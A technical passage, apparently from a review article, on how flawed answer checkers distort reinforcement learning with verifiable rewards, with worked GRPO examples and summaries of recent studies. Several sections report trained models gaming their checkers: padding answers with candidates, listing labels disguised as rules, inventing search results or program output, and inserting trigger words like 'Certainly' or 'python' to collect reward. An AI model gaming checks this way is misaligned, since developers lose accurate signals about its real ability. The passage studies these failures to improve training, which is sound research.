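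A judge can agree well with people overall and still do poorly on the disputed answers, which determine the false-negative rate. GPT-4o's kappa comes from a sample of all responses, including ones that match the reference character for character. Huang and colleagues tested smaller models on only the responses that Math-Verify hadn't accepted, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When Qwen2.5-7B called one of these responses correct, it was right 84% of the time on average, but it recognised only 51% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, both worse than the rule-based checker.

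A small model's verdicts therefore give a poor estimate of a checker's recall. A large model's verdicts are more useful, but a developer should still hand-check a random sample of the responses the checker rejected, including those the model also rejected.

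## How wrong answers earn the reward

The checkers that reject many correct answers rarely accept wrong ones. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that passed were correct. But that figure includes correct answers reached by luck or bad reasoning, depends on the reference answers being right, and doesn't cover looser rules such as containment.

### Guessing

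Suppose a question has four options and the policy guesses at random. Each response matches with probability 1/4, so a group of eight contains at least one match with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. The most likely number of matches is two, in which case GRPO gives each match an advantage of +1.73 and each miss −0.58.

With three equally likely labels, the share of groups with a match rises to 96%. With ten possible answers it is 57%, and with a thousand it is 0.8%. (Real guesses aren't spread evenly. A policy asked how many real roots an equation has will mostly guess small numbers, so it will be right more often than the range of integers suggests.)

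If every response is a blind guess, whether it is correct doesn't depend on the reasoning before it. Over many questions, the rewards and penalties for any one style of reasoning roughly cancel, leaving noise. But the policy can still learn the correct letter for a question that training repeats, without learning why it is right. It can also learn to prefer C if C is correct more often than the other options.

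Guessing does more damage when some responses in the group are sound. Suppose two of the eight solve the problem properly and six guess. If all six guess wrong, the two sound responses each have an advantage of +1.73. If two of the six guess correctly, all four matching responses have an advantage of +1.00. The update then favours the sound responses less and makes two worthless arguments more likely. This is why OpenAI recommends tasks that are hard to guess.

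### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating questions into programs, encountered this problem long before the term RLVR existed. Liang and colleagues described a "spurious" program that confused place of birth with place of death. A developer can expose the error by running the program on someone who was born in one place and died in another. Reasoning written in English is harder to test because a developer can't run it on a second case.

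*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) includes several responses that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. One problem is to find how many more hours Jo needs to finish a 210-page book, given that she is on page 90 and was on page 60 an hour ago. The response subtracts 90 from 60, concludes that she read −30 pages, then divides the remaining 120 pages by 30 and gets the correct answer, 4. Another problem is to find which of five numbers doesn't round to 65.14. The response claims that 65.141 rounds to "65.1 or 65.15", makes similar claims about other options, and still picks the right letter.

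An answer match compares only the final 4 with the reference, so the response about Jo scores the same as a sound one. GRPO therefore rewards the claim that she read −30 pages along with the rest of the response.

How often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning depends on what counts as faulty. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Three frontier models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and physicists and language models looked for the first false step. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. In eight of those, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two solutions, 1.3%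 of those with correct answers, lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. One of the two answered a question about whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The solution argued from the amplitude instead of the frequency, and its answer was correct because the mute lowers both.

The 1.3% is reassuring, but it comes from strong models on questions the researchers chose partly because they are hard to guess. A weaker policy answering multiple-choice questions would probably do worse. The labels are also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

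Yeadon and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect answer match would detect errors in reasoning. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers but none of the 24 that had a correct answer and a false step. Eight language models that read the solutions had a similar weakness. Telling them the correct answer raised the share of errors they found by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the solution's answer was right.

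A model may also write reasoning that has little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward that depended only on the answer. To measure whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. An average difference near 0 means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it. The average difference fell during training on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and ended below 0.1 on 18.

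In a second test, another language model tried to infer the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. Agreement between the two attempts fell on 17 tasks, which means the reasoning had become less complete or less clear. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

These results don't show that the reasoning was wrong. On the tasks where both measures ended low, the model learned about as well when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer without reasoning, so it may not have needed to reason. But the results are a problem for people who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

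A model may also reach the right answer by remembering it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts flawed solutions with correct answers into six types. The most serious is the "miracle step", where the solution jumps to the right answer without deriving it. The paper finds a correlation between these jumps and answers the model could recall without reasoning, but notes that easy or guessable problems could also explain it.

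In tasks that involve tools, a model can skip the intended procedure. The model in *R1-Searcher* (2025) was supposed to look up facts with a search engine, but it sometimes wrote the "retrieved" documents itself without sending a query. The researchers added format rules to stop this, since a reward based only on the answer would have rewarded invented documents whenever they led to the right answer.

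### Listing several answers

A policy that can't reliably pick the correct answer can still pass a containment test by listing every candidate. If the possible labels are "yes", "no" and "needs review", a response that gives all three always passes. Even responses that happen to mention just a second candidate match slightly more often, so training gradually favours longer answers.

*R1-Searcher* compared containment with exact match and word-overlap F1 as rewards for answering questions. The model trained on containment often wrote long answers that included the correct one along with irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a reward it calls exact match also wrote very long answers, to raise the chance of including the right one. A strict exact match would give such answers 0, so the reward was probably closer to a containment test.

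A reward based only on recall has the same weakness, because extra words never lower it. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a policy rewarded for the share of the reference's words in its answer added a lot of irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but the policy then used the permitted space to list candidate answers. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in a model learning which chemistry tools to call. When rewarded only for the share of required tools it called, the model learned to call every tool. Its F1 for choosing tools was 32.82, compared with 95.38 when the reward also counted precision.

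F1 limits padding but still rewards some hedging. Suppose the reference is one word and each of two candidates has a 50% chance of being right. Naming one gives an expected F1 of 0.5. Naming both gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. More generally, naming both has the higher expected F1 whenever the second candidate is more than half as likely as the first. Under exact match, naming both always scores 0. This may partly explain why, in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), answers were about 18% longer on average under F1 than under exact match early in training.

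Better comparison doesn't prevent padded answers if the reward favours long lists. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to name the smallest set of facts that forced an access-control decision. The system had only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could grade every answer without error. The model still padded its answers when the reward gave more weight to including enough facts than to leaving out unnecessary ones.

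### An error of one in ten thousand

A checker with a numeric tolerance can accept a wrong answer even when the policy gives only one answer. In Xin's audit, the numeric step of the three-step checker accepts a relative difference of up to 0.0001, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. The same error of 1 fails when the reference is 9,000 and the answer is 9,001, because the allowed difference is then only 0.9.

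Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The other three checkers in the audit rejected all 1,287. The overall error rate of 16.0% therefore depends on how many large references the test includes. The checker might make no such errors on a dataset like DAPO's, whose rewritten questions mostly have small integer answers, but many on counting problems with large answers.

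At a million, the checker accepts anything within 100, while NVIDIA's tolerance of one millionth only begins to accept errors of one.

A policy can't exploit the tolerance without nearly solving the problem, so this seems unlikely to make training collapse. It is more likely to leave some mistakes uncorrected. For example, a common off-by-one error is to count both ends of a range when only one belongs, and the policy would get full reward for it if the answer were large enough. Xin didn't train any models, so the size of this effect is unknown. A simple fix is to compare integers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

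### Labels in place of a rule

Some checkers test a property that usually goes with a correct answer rather than the answer itself. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a short logical rule that separates the two, such as:

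`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

Suppose the rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can write this rule correctly in many ways by renaming the variables or reordering the conditions, and an exact match would reject most of them. The usual checker therefore runs the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the right labels.

A model can pass that test by writing one line such as `eastbound(train0).` for each eastbound train, which gets every label right without stating a rule. Some outputs looked like rules but only listed the cars belonging to eastbound trains. The paper suggests that training may favour disguising the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to write its answers in the form of rules.

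To detect the shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and reran the same output. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list that mentions `train0` doesn't. The table shows some of their results on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

| Model | Shortcuts, all levels | Shortcuts, hardest level | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
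| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

On the hardest level, the usual checker would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about three quarters of the puzzles, almost all of them by listing labels. None of the models trained without RLVR took this shortcut, and neither did some trained with it, including OLMo-3 32B. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took it. The comparison between companies is weaker evidence because it relies on a presumption about how OpenAI trained its models.

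A training experiment supports the causal claim more directly. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual checker and the other by the version with new names. In the first run, the rewards from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual checker's reward kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model and one type of puzzle, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often the same thing happens in mathematics.

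### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a flawless comparison rewards that wrong answer and penalises every correct one. Wrong references aren't rare in difficult material. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound.

Some earlier experiments had suggested that wrong reference answers hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose references were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those references by hand and found that eight were correct. The references were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected, and it had mistakenly rejected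 some correct ones.

They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem, and Math-Verify and a second language model compared the supposedly wrong reference with that list. They removed the problems whose reference matched, which made up 16.4% of the data, the share quoted earlier, and kept the other 12,769. The true share of correct references could be lower, because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid. It could also be higher, because at 16.4% a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct references only about 1% of the time. However, a hand check of 100 of the second model's decisions found no errors.

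Zhu and Kang used the cleaned data to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Compared with training on correct references, training on only wrong ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Accuracy was no better than with a reward given for any boxed answer. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, five variants of the training algorithm, some designed for noisy rewards, did little better than plain GRPO.

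The training reward did not show that the references were wrong. It averaged 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones, because the wrong ones were mistakes that this model tends to make and could easily repeat. A typing error in a reference would rarely earn the model a reward, since few responses would match it.

Reference answers that no policy would naturally produce can still lower accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Accidental matches may explain part of the drop. In one of their groups of 16 responses, a single match would have an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 responses −0.26 each, including any that were correct.

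Mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372, or 62%. The reward depended on whether the policy's query returned the same data as the reference query. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

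Replacing the string match with a language model might not help. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models flawed solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were certified as correct. The models flagged errors 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no reference answer.

### Whether exact match can be gamed

According to Gupta and Joshi, developers have widely assumed that verifiable rewards are hard to game, and the paper on PRIME, a method that also rewards individual reasoning steps, calls exact match unhackable. This is true in the sense that no clever wording can make "71" equal "72". A learned checker lacks this protection. When Huang and colleagues trained policies against several checkers, one policy learned to fool a checker that was a fine-tuned language model, using a single character such as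 "{" or long meaningless text. They sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. The fine-tuned checker's reward drifted away from those verdicts, but the rule-based checker's did not.

That is good evidence against one kind of gaming, in which the policy finds a string that the comparison wrongly accepts. It doesn't cover guesses, bad reasoning or wrong reference answers, because the comparison works as designed in those cases. The claim also doesn't extend to every program that people call exact match, since many delete units, take the last number in the text or allow a tolerance.

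*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a developer can't tell which accepted responses are correct from the training run alone, even with a record of every prompt, response, reward and gradient. If the policy writes the same response in two cases and the checker accepts it in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same records, even if the response deserves the reward in only one case. Only outside information, such as a person's marking, could distinguish the two. GPT-4o's verdicts were outside information, but if GPT-4o judged these responses as it did in the audit, by comparing answers with references, it would also have approved a lucky guess or an answer that repeated a wrong reference.

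## What checker errors do to training

### One error in a group of eight

Three of the eight responses to Natalia's problem in the earlier group were correct. If one of those three ends in `\boxed{72 clips}`, the checker rejects it. Only two responses then match, so the mean reward falls from 0.375 to 0.25 and all eight advantages change. The last column shows the opposite error, where the checker accepts all three correct answers and one wrong one.

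| Response | No errors | One correct answer rejected | One wrong answer accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, accepted | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Correct, rejected | none | −0.58 | none |
| Wrong, accepted | none | none | +1.00 |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| *Average for correct minus average for wrong* | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1.60 |

The rejected response gets the same −0.58 as the five wrong ones, so the update makes both its correct arithmetic and the word "clips" less likely. The update raises the probability of the other two correct responses more than before. Correct responses still average higher than wrong ones, at +0.96 against −0.58, but the gap is smaller than before.

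An error does more damage when correct answers are scarce. If only one of the eight answers is correct and the checker rejects it, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If the checker also accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the correct one gets −0.38, and the update reinforces the wrong answer.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let *n* be the false-negative rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct and not on its wording, its format or the question. A correct response then has an average reward of 1 − n and a wrong one an average reward of f. The difference is

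J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n.

If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, correct responses get an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones get 0.05. The difference, 0.85, is what statisticians call Youden's index, or J. A perfect checker has a J of 1, so an algorithm that only subtracts the group mean gets, on average, 85% of the signal it would get from a perfect checker.

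GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the group with a rejected answer, the checker accepted two thirds of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so J was 0.67, σ was 0.433, and the formula gives a difference of 1.54. For a policy that solves a problem 3/8 of the time, error rates of 10% and 5% reduce the difference from 2.07 to about 1.76 in a large group.

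Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how training proceeds. If *w* is the policy's probability of answering a problem wrongly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case *w* changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, their frequency doesn't change systematically. If J is negative, they become more common until they replace the right ones. Random errors would therefore affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps.

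The prediction assumes small updates, a policy that already gives some correct answers, and no KL term. With a KL term, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy ends up giving more wrong answers than it would with a higher J, however long it trains.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using groups of eight and no KL term. They scored each program with unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, and then flipped some of the results at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

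| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still behind, so the results don't show that noisy runs eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown past the length limit as the policy got worse, and the software gave those responses a reward of zero, which would have pushed J down further.

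The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because one had only false negatives and the other only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite order, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation explains the result better. This policy solved far fewer than half of the problems, and when most answers are wrong, accepting many of them at random adds variation unrelated to correctness. GRPO divides by that variation. For the same J, J/σ implies that false positives slow training more than false negatives on problems the policy solves less than half the time, and the reverse is true on problems it solves more than half the time.

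### Flipping whole questions or single responses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how random reward errors affect training on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with a rule-based answer checker, using PPO without a KL term. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they reversed the reward for every response, so correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1.

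The untrained model scored about 5% on MATH-500. When trained with no rewards flipped, it peaked at 75.85%. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions, for correct and wrong answers alike, reduces J to 0.2, but the model still peaked at 72.02%. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the apparently small loss from a checker that is wrong 40% of the time less impressive. They rewarded the same model for using 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers, and its score peaked at 70.21%. It later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore didn't require any information about which answers were correct. Accurate checking peaked 5.64 points above the phrase reward, while the run with 40% flips peaked only 1.81 points above it.

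Tolerance for flips also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B withstood 40% flips but learned more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score fell to 0 at 30%. J was 0.4 in the Llama run, twice the value that the Qwen models withstood, so a positive J doesn't guarantee learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning before training, and Llama did worse than the Qwen models even without flips.

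Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of code with unit tests, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Flipping only 10% of single responses lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points compared with the clean run, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept it within 2 points.

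J can't explain this, because J is 0.7 for the first kind of flip and 0.8 for the second. The unanimous groups may explain it. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker flips the whole group, all eight rewards become 1 and there is still no gradient. If the checker instead flips each reward independently with a probability of 10%, at least one reward changes in 57% of such groups. If only one reward flips, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 even though it is no better than the others.

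Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because a checker that can't parse one form of an answer will reject every response that uses it. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, who measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt. Shared difficulty may account for part of that correlation.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A string-matching checker's errors are systematic rather than random. It may reject every answer with a unit or accept every number within a tolerance. A policy can learn to avoid or trigger these errors, which changes the error rates during training. The derivation of J doesn't account for this if it treats the rates as constants.

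*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these errors from random ones. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimals per problem, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and put its answer in a box. A program generated new problems throughout, along with their correct answers, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the flawed reward.

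Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base or OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four responses per problem, and used a checker that was accurate except for one kind of added error. The table shows the trained models' average accuracy on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
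| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if it doesn't contain `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
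| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%, with the sampling settings used in training. (With less random sampling, the figures were 53.3% and 28.3%.)

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. For example, the symbol `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, was common in ordinary responses. When the checker rejected responses containing it, the policy first stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker.

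Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise doesn't significantly affect final performance, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. More training might have closed that gap, but the experiment doesn't show that. At the same 50% rate, false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, as J/σ predicts for a policy that solves most of its problems. For Qwen, false positives hurt slightly more.

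Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so responses within each group had the same reward and learning stopped. Accuracy leveled off instead of falling, because a roughly right answer still requires most of the arithmetic.

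The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then usually worked through the sum as before. With "python", it learned to write a short program and make up the program's output. In one example, it answered −33.054 to the problem above, where the correct answer is 79.637. True accuracy fell to almost zero while the checker kept giving the full reward.

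These outcomes were similar with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one phrase stalls training and another ruins it

"Certainly" and "python" are both irrelevant to arithmetic, but responses containing one behave differently from responses containing the other. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a phrase as the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a perfect checker.

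In Natalia's group, each correct response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If a phrase occurs in two correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about +0.60. If the phrase occurs in one correct response and three wrong ones, it is about −0.26. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany correct answers.

The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the checker accepted any response that contained the chosen phrase. These four cases show the main outcomes:

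| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases with positive values spread and led to plateaus. The policy could use them while adding correctly, but once nearly every response contained the phrase, the reward did little to correct the remaining mistakes.

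The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but led to opposite outcomes. When the checker rewarded "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common at the start, and it disappeared as the policy learned the task. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct answers don't reinforce a phrase that usually accompanies wrong ones. But the flawed checker still gave full reward to any response containing the phrase, so the outcome may have depended on whether the phrase or correct answers became common first. Correct answers also earned the reward, so once they were common, the phrase offered no advantage over them.

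Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a drop in accuracy that follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. The four cases don't fit this pattern, because the product for "let me verify" lies between those for "reason step by" and "add the first", but accuracy was higher than with either. Egashira and colleagues say only that both factors matter.

A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the checker's overall error rate, as two further experiments by Egashira and colleagues show. In the first, they limited the approximate checker's tolerance to one side, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to aim too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides of the right answer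 roughly balance.

In the second, they gave the same flawed checkers to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that already had instruction training. It never wrote "python", so that flaw had no effect on it. A numeric tolerance hurt it more than it had hurt the other models. Accuracy collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001, where it stayed on a plateau. That is the tolerance of the three-step checker in Xin's audit, so even a very narrow margin can stop a policy from improving if it already produces many near misses. (Near misses are more common with long decimals than with small integers.)

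A trigger also does less harm if it doesn't always work. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

### Escaping a checker that rejects English

The study's most extreme source of false negatives was a checker that used a software library to identify the response's language and gave 0 to any response in English, even if the answer was correct. Since the models normally answered in English, the false-negative rate began near 100%, and J was close to zero. If the errors had been random at that rate, the policy would have learned almost nothing.

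The rate fell quickly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the library misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a `\[` rule. They improved because they occasionally wrote correct responses that the checker accepted, and training made such responses more common.

The same process can help a policy adapt to a strict string match. If the reference is "0.5" and the checker rejects `\frac{1}{2}`, a policy that sometimes writes the decimal will learn to write it more often. But the policy can't adapt if the checker rejects every form it produces, or every answer in a whole subject. Egashira and colleagues expect no useful signal from a subject where every answer is rejected, however long training lasts.

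Escaping one checker error can also change how another affects a model. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English word, so its training was only delayed. OLMo, which had stayed with English, collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues chose these errors by hand and added them to one arithmetic task, so the experiments show what a given error pattern can do but not how often it occurs in real checkers. Rejecting an unfamiliar format and allowing a numeric tolerance resemble faults in real answer checkers, while rewarding a single word is closer to a weakness of language models used as judges.

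### What a survey of 58 studies reconciles

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, and that false positives cause plateaus or collapse if the policy can learn to trigger them. Systematic errors that the policy can't turn into a reward tend to lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. In one of their examples, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

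This resolves several apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues studied random flips in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data destructive, studied wrong reference answers that the model tends to produce. The failure that Lv and colleagues saw at 50% flips is what Rad and colleagues predict when J is zero.

Training conditions account for another disagreement. Random flips lowered El Mansouri and colleagues' results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, whereas Rad and colleagues predict no lasting loss. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping, and Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery doesn't cover training with a KL penalty. In a short test, restoring the clipping rule raised the result with random flips by about 6 points.

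Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The weak point of this classification is that a developer may not know whether the policy can do that until training has gone wrong. Based on the phrase experiment, a developer could measure before training how often a suspected trigger occurs, but that only helps with triggers the developer has thought of.

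The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

The reliance on Qwen matters because some of its gains don't depend on correct rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

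Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the clipping rule strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The sums in the study by Egashira and colleagues avoid this problem because a program generated them for the experiment, but they are much simpler than the problems developers usually train on.

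## Answer format as something the model learns

An answer checker with an extraction step rewards a response only if the answer is correct and the policy writes it where the extractor searches. Training can therefore raise the reward by teaching the policy where to write the answer, without making it better at the task.

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly and boxes half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. A checker that reads only boxed answers rewards 30% of its responses. If the policy learns to box every answer, the checker rewards 60%, even though no more answers are correct. If the policy learns to answer every question correctly but still boxes only half of its answers, the checker rewards 50%.

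The same thing happens within a group. Take eight responses to Natalia's problem, two of each kind:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72, in a box | 1 | +1.73 |
| 72, in the text only | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong number, in a box | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong number, in the text only | 0 | −0.58 |

The four correct responses average an advantage of +0.58 and the four wrong ones −0.58. The averages are the same for the four boxed and four unboxed responses, respectively, so the update reinforces the box as strongly as the right answer. The box is probably easier to learn, because the same few characters work for every problem. Lyu cites a report by Xiaomi's language-model team, whose model mainly adapted to the extraction function in its first steps of reinforcement learning.

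Learning the format is useful if other software will read the answer from the same place, but it becomes a problem when someone takes the higher score as evidence of better reasoning.

### A separate reward for the format

Some recipes reward the format explicitly:

total = match + w × format

Here *match* is 1 for a correct boxed answer and 0 otherwise, *format* is 1 if the response contains a non-empty box and 0 otherwise, and *w* is a small weight, such as 0.1. With *w* = 0.1, a correct boxed answer earns 1.1, a wrong boxed answer earns 0.1, and an unboxed response earns 0.

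The table shows two groups of eight answers. Every answer in the first group is wrong, so a match reward alone would teach the model nothing. In the second group, one of the boxed answers is right.

| Group | Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Mean subtracted only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong | 5 boxed | 0.1 | +0.77 | +0.04 |
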